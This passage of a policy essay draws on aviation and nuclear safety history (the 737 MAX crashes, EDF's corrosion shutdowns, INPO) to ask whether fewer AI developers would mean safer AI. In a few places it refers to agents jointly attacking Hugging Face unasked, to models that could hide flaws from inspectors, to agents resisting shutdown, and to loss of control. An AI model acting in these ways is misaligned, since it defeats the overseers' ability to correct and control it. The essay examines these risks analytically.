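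Some of the authorised employees knew about the problems with MCAS and didn't tell the FAA, though in several cases they had no duty to. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced "undue pressure". In March 2016, Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later, FAA officials who didn't know about the change agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure calls the FAA's failure a case of regulatory capture.

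On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX leaving Jakarta triggered MCAS, Boeing's automated flight-control software, more than 20 times, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA then estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on one. On 10 March 2019, the same failure killed 157 people on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, for a total of 346 deaths. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did, so having several regulators helped more than having few manufacturers.

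The commercial pressure on Boeing came from a single rival, and it continued after the number of large makers fell from three to two in 1997. One close competitor was likewise enough to make OpenAI declare its "code red". A monopolist wouldn't have received American Airlines' warning, but it would also have had less reason to offer airlines a better aircraft.

Boeing had the money for a safer design. It spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks between 2013 and 2019, about six times the estimated extra cost of a new aircraft. Airlines with low profits have tended to have more accidents, but Boeing cut costs on safety even though it was rich and in a two-firm market. Some current and former employees blame the 1997 merger for making Boeing put profits ahead of engineering. That is plausible, but recollections after a disaster are fairly weak evidence, and a company can shift its focus towards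 profits without a merger.

### The door plug, and Boeing in 2026

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The NTSB, the independent agency that investigates American air accidents, found that four bolts had been missing from the panel (*Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, 2025). Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to repair rivets but hadn't recorded doing so, so nobody inspected it after they closed it. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and oversight of its workers. It also found that the FAA had failed to make Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" problems with how Boeing removed parts.

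The fault this time was in manufacturing, at a factory the FAA had good reason to watch closely after the two crashes. A regulator that watches a small number of companies closely may therefore still fail to fix even the problems it knows about.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the FAA said afterwards that it had "fundamentally changed" how it oversees Boeing. The agency also capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, then raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a regulator to set the pace of a leading company, though finished aircraft are much easier to count than advances in AI.

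Boeing has since regained some of its delegated powers. On 17 July 2026, the FAA said it would let the company issue airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft is fit to fly, which is separate from approving its design. The decision followed an eight-month safety review (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*).

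In October the FAA approved the design of the 737 MAX 10, the largest version of the MAX. Boeing (2026) says the plane has an improved system for measuring angle of attack, the measurement whose false readings set off MCAS. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the approval also triggers new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet.

### One reactor design, many copies

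Some countries have standardised their nuclear reactors more than others. American utilities bought reactors from four main vendors and often had them customised. France chose one vendor, Framatome, and one operator, EDF, which in 2021 ran 56 reactors in three main series.

Standard designs simplify a regulator's work. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can certify a reactor design once, and later applicants who use it don't have to reargue the same questions. Operators of identical reactors can also learn from each other's mistakes if they hear about them. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators misread what was happening, but they recovered in time. An engineer at the vendor, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to warn its other customers. It hadn't done so by March 1979, when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island,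 another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators there made a similar mistake, and part of the core melted.

But every copy of a design may have the same fault. In late 2021, EDF found cracks in pipes at its Civaux plant that carry emergency cooling water to the reactor. The cause was stress corrosion, in which metal under strain slowly cracks in a corrosive environment. EDF shut down all four reactors of its newest series and then found cracks in an older series too. By spring 2022, 12 reactors were out of service because of confirmed or suspected corrosion.

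Maintenance delayed by the pandemic kept other reactors closed too, and at times more than half the fleet was shut. EDF's French nuclear output fell 23%, from 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022, its lowest level since 1988. France, normally Europe's largest exporter of electricity, imported more than it exported that year.

Nobody was hurt, and standardisation helped with the repairs because EDF could develop one way of finding the cracks and use it everywhere. Variety also helped, because EDF's 32 oldest reactors had a different pipe layout that was much less prone to cracking. If all 56 had shared the newest layout, France might have had to choose between widespread blackouts and running reactors with cracked emergency pipes. Even with this variety, the nuclear safety authority accepted a plan that gave EDF until 2025 to check the whole fleet.

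A government whose hospitals and banks relied on AI models with a shared flaw could face the same choice. Unlike a cracked pipe, however, a model might hide its flaw from inspectors or change while they decide what to do.

### Operators that policed each other

After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators realised that a bad accident at any plant could close all of them. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees describes how it works in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Teams that include staff from other companies' plants inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The grades are not public, but chief executives hear about them at a private meeting with their peers. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium.

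Operators also have a direct financial stake in each other's safety. Under federal law, if an accident at one plant costs more than its insurance covers, the owners of all the other plants have to contribute. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor.

Peer pressure worked partly because the government could step in. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board to change the company's leadership, and senior executives left.

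The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a good precedent for AI developers inspecting each other, but a poor argument for having fewer of them, because it began with dozens of members. Cooperation was easy because most members were local monopolies, so a utility in Ohio lost nothing by teaching one in Georgia how to run a reactor. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they looked only at public ones, whereas INPO's inspectors go inside the plant.

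### When competitive owners took over reactors

Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities sold almost half the country's roughly 100 reactors to companies that competed in electricity markets. Regulators had let the utilities charge customers enough to cover their costs. The new owners had to rely on what they could earn in the market, and some people feared that they would neglect safety.

Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared changes in safety at reactors that were sold and reactors that weren't, using records of unplanned shutdowns, fires, workers' radiation exposure and serious violations. Safety seemed to improve after the sales, even though the sold reactors also produced more electricity.

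A likely reason is that the new owners lost money whenever a reactor stopped, which gave them a strong incentive to prevent the faults that cause shutdowns. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $960,000 a day.

Hausman's result is evidence against the claim that competition always makes companies in dangerous industries careless. It is weaker evidence about how many companies there should be, because the sales also concentrated ownership. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) reports that most companies once owned only one or two reactors, but the three largest came to control more than a third of American nuclear capacity. So the improvement could have come from stronger incentives or from more experienced owners. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and INPO also kept inspecting every plant, whoever owned it.

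### What frontier AI lacks

Airbus attributes the fall in accidents to technology, regulation, training and safety culture. Much of this depends on institutions that airlines and nuclear operators built over decades, and frontier AI has few of them.

| Cause of better safety | In aviation or nuclear power | In frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent investigators | The NTSB can demand evidence and publishes what it finds | Mostly missing. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation and within limits OpenAI set |
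| Mandatory reporting | Airlines and reactor operators must report accidents and many lesser events | Partial. Some rules require reports of serious incidents, mainly to officials |
| Liability | Reactor owners must carry insurance and help pay for each other's accidents | Partial. Victims can sue, but developers don't have to insure against a catastrophe |
| Mature technology | A design stays in service for decades, so faults have time to appear | Missing. Developers replace their best models within months |

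A government could supply the first three whether there were three developers or nine. It can't make the technology mature by reducing the number of developers, although slower development would give people more time to learn from each model.

The comparison gives the least support to the claim that a concentrated AI industry would be as safe as aviation. Airlines can refuse to buy aircraft from Boeing and Airbus, regulators can ground them, and a crash doesn't spread to other aircraft. None of these limits would necessarily apply to an AI developer that kept its most dangerous system on its own computers.

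### Why small accidents reveal little about large ones

A long run without a catastrophe is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose nine developers each operate for three years without one, for a total of 27 developer-years. Even if their risks are constant, equal and independent, this record can't rule out a risk of about 10% a year for each developer with 95% confidence. Ruling out a risk above 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 developer-years, or more than three centuries with nine developers. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so they can measure very small risks directly.

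Counting lesser accidents gives more data, but they may have different causes from major ones. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had treated its falling rate of workplace injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe. A drop in slips and cuts had little to do with the risk of a tower overflowing with fuel. A developer could similarly teach its agents to stop deleting files without making them any less likely to resist shutdown once they were able to.

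Rare disasters can also outweigh frequent small accidents. Suppose AI causes 100 accidents a year that cost $1 million each, and there is a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The small accidents cost $100 million a year, and the catastrophe costs an average of $10 billion a year. If a change in the industry halved the number of small accidents but raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe to 0.11%, it would save $50 million a year and add $1 billion a year in expected harm. The accident statistics would show only the drop in small accidents.

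Aviation became safe largely by investigating crashes and fixing what caused them. Even with that system, regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after a second crash. The same approach would not work after a permanent loss of control over AI, because nobody would be able to apply the lesson.

Small incidents are most useful when they follow the same path a disaster would. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse did no serious harm, but it was a better warning about Three Mile Island than any count of minor injuries at nuclear plants. The attack on Hugging Face may be a similar warning for AI, since many agents worked together to do something nobody had asked for. Investigators would learn more from finding out what stopped those agents, and whether it would stop more capable ones, than from comparing developers' incident counts.
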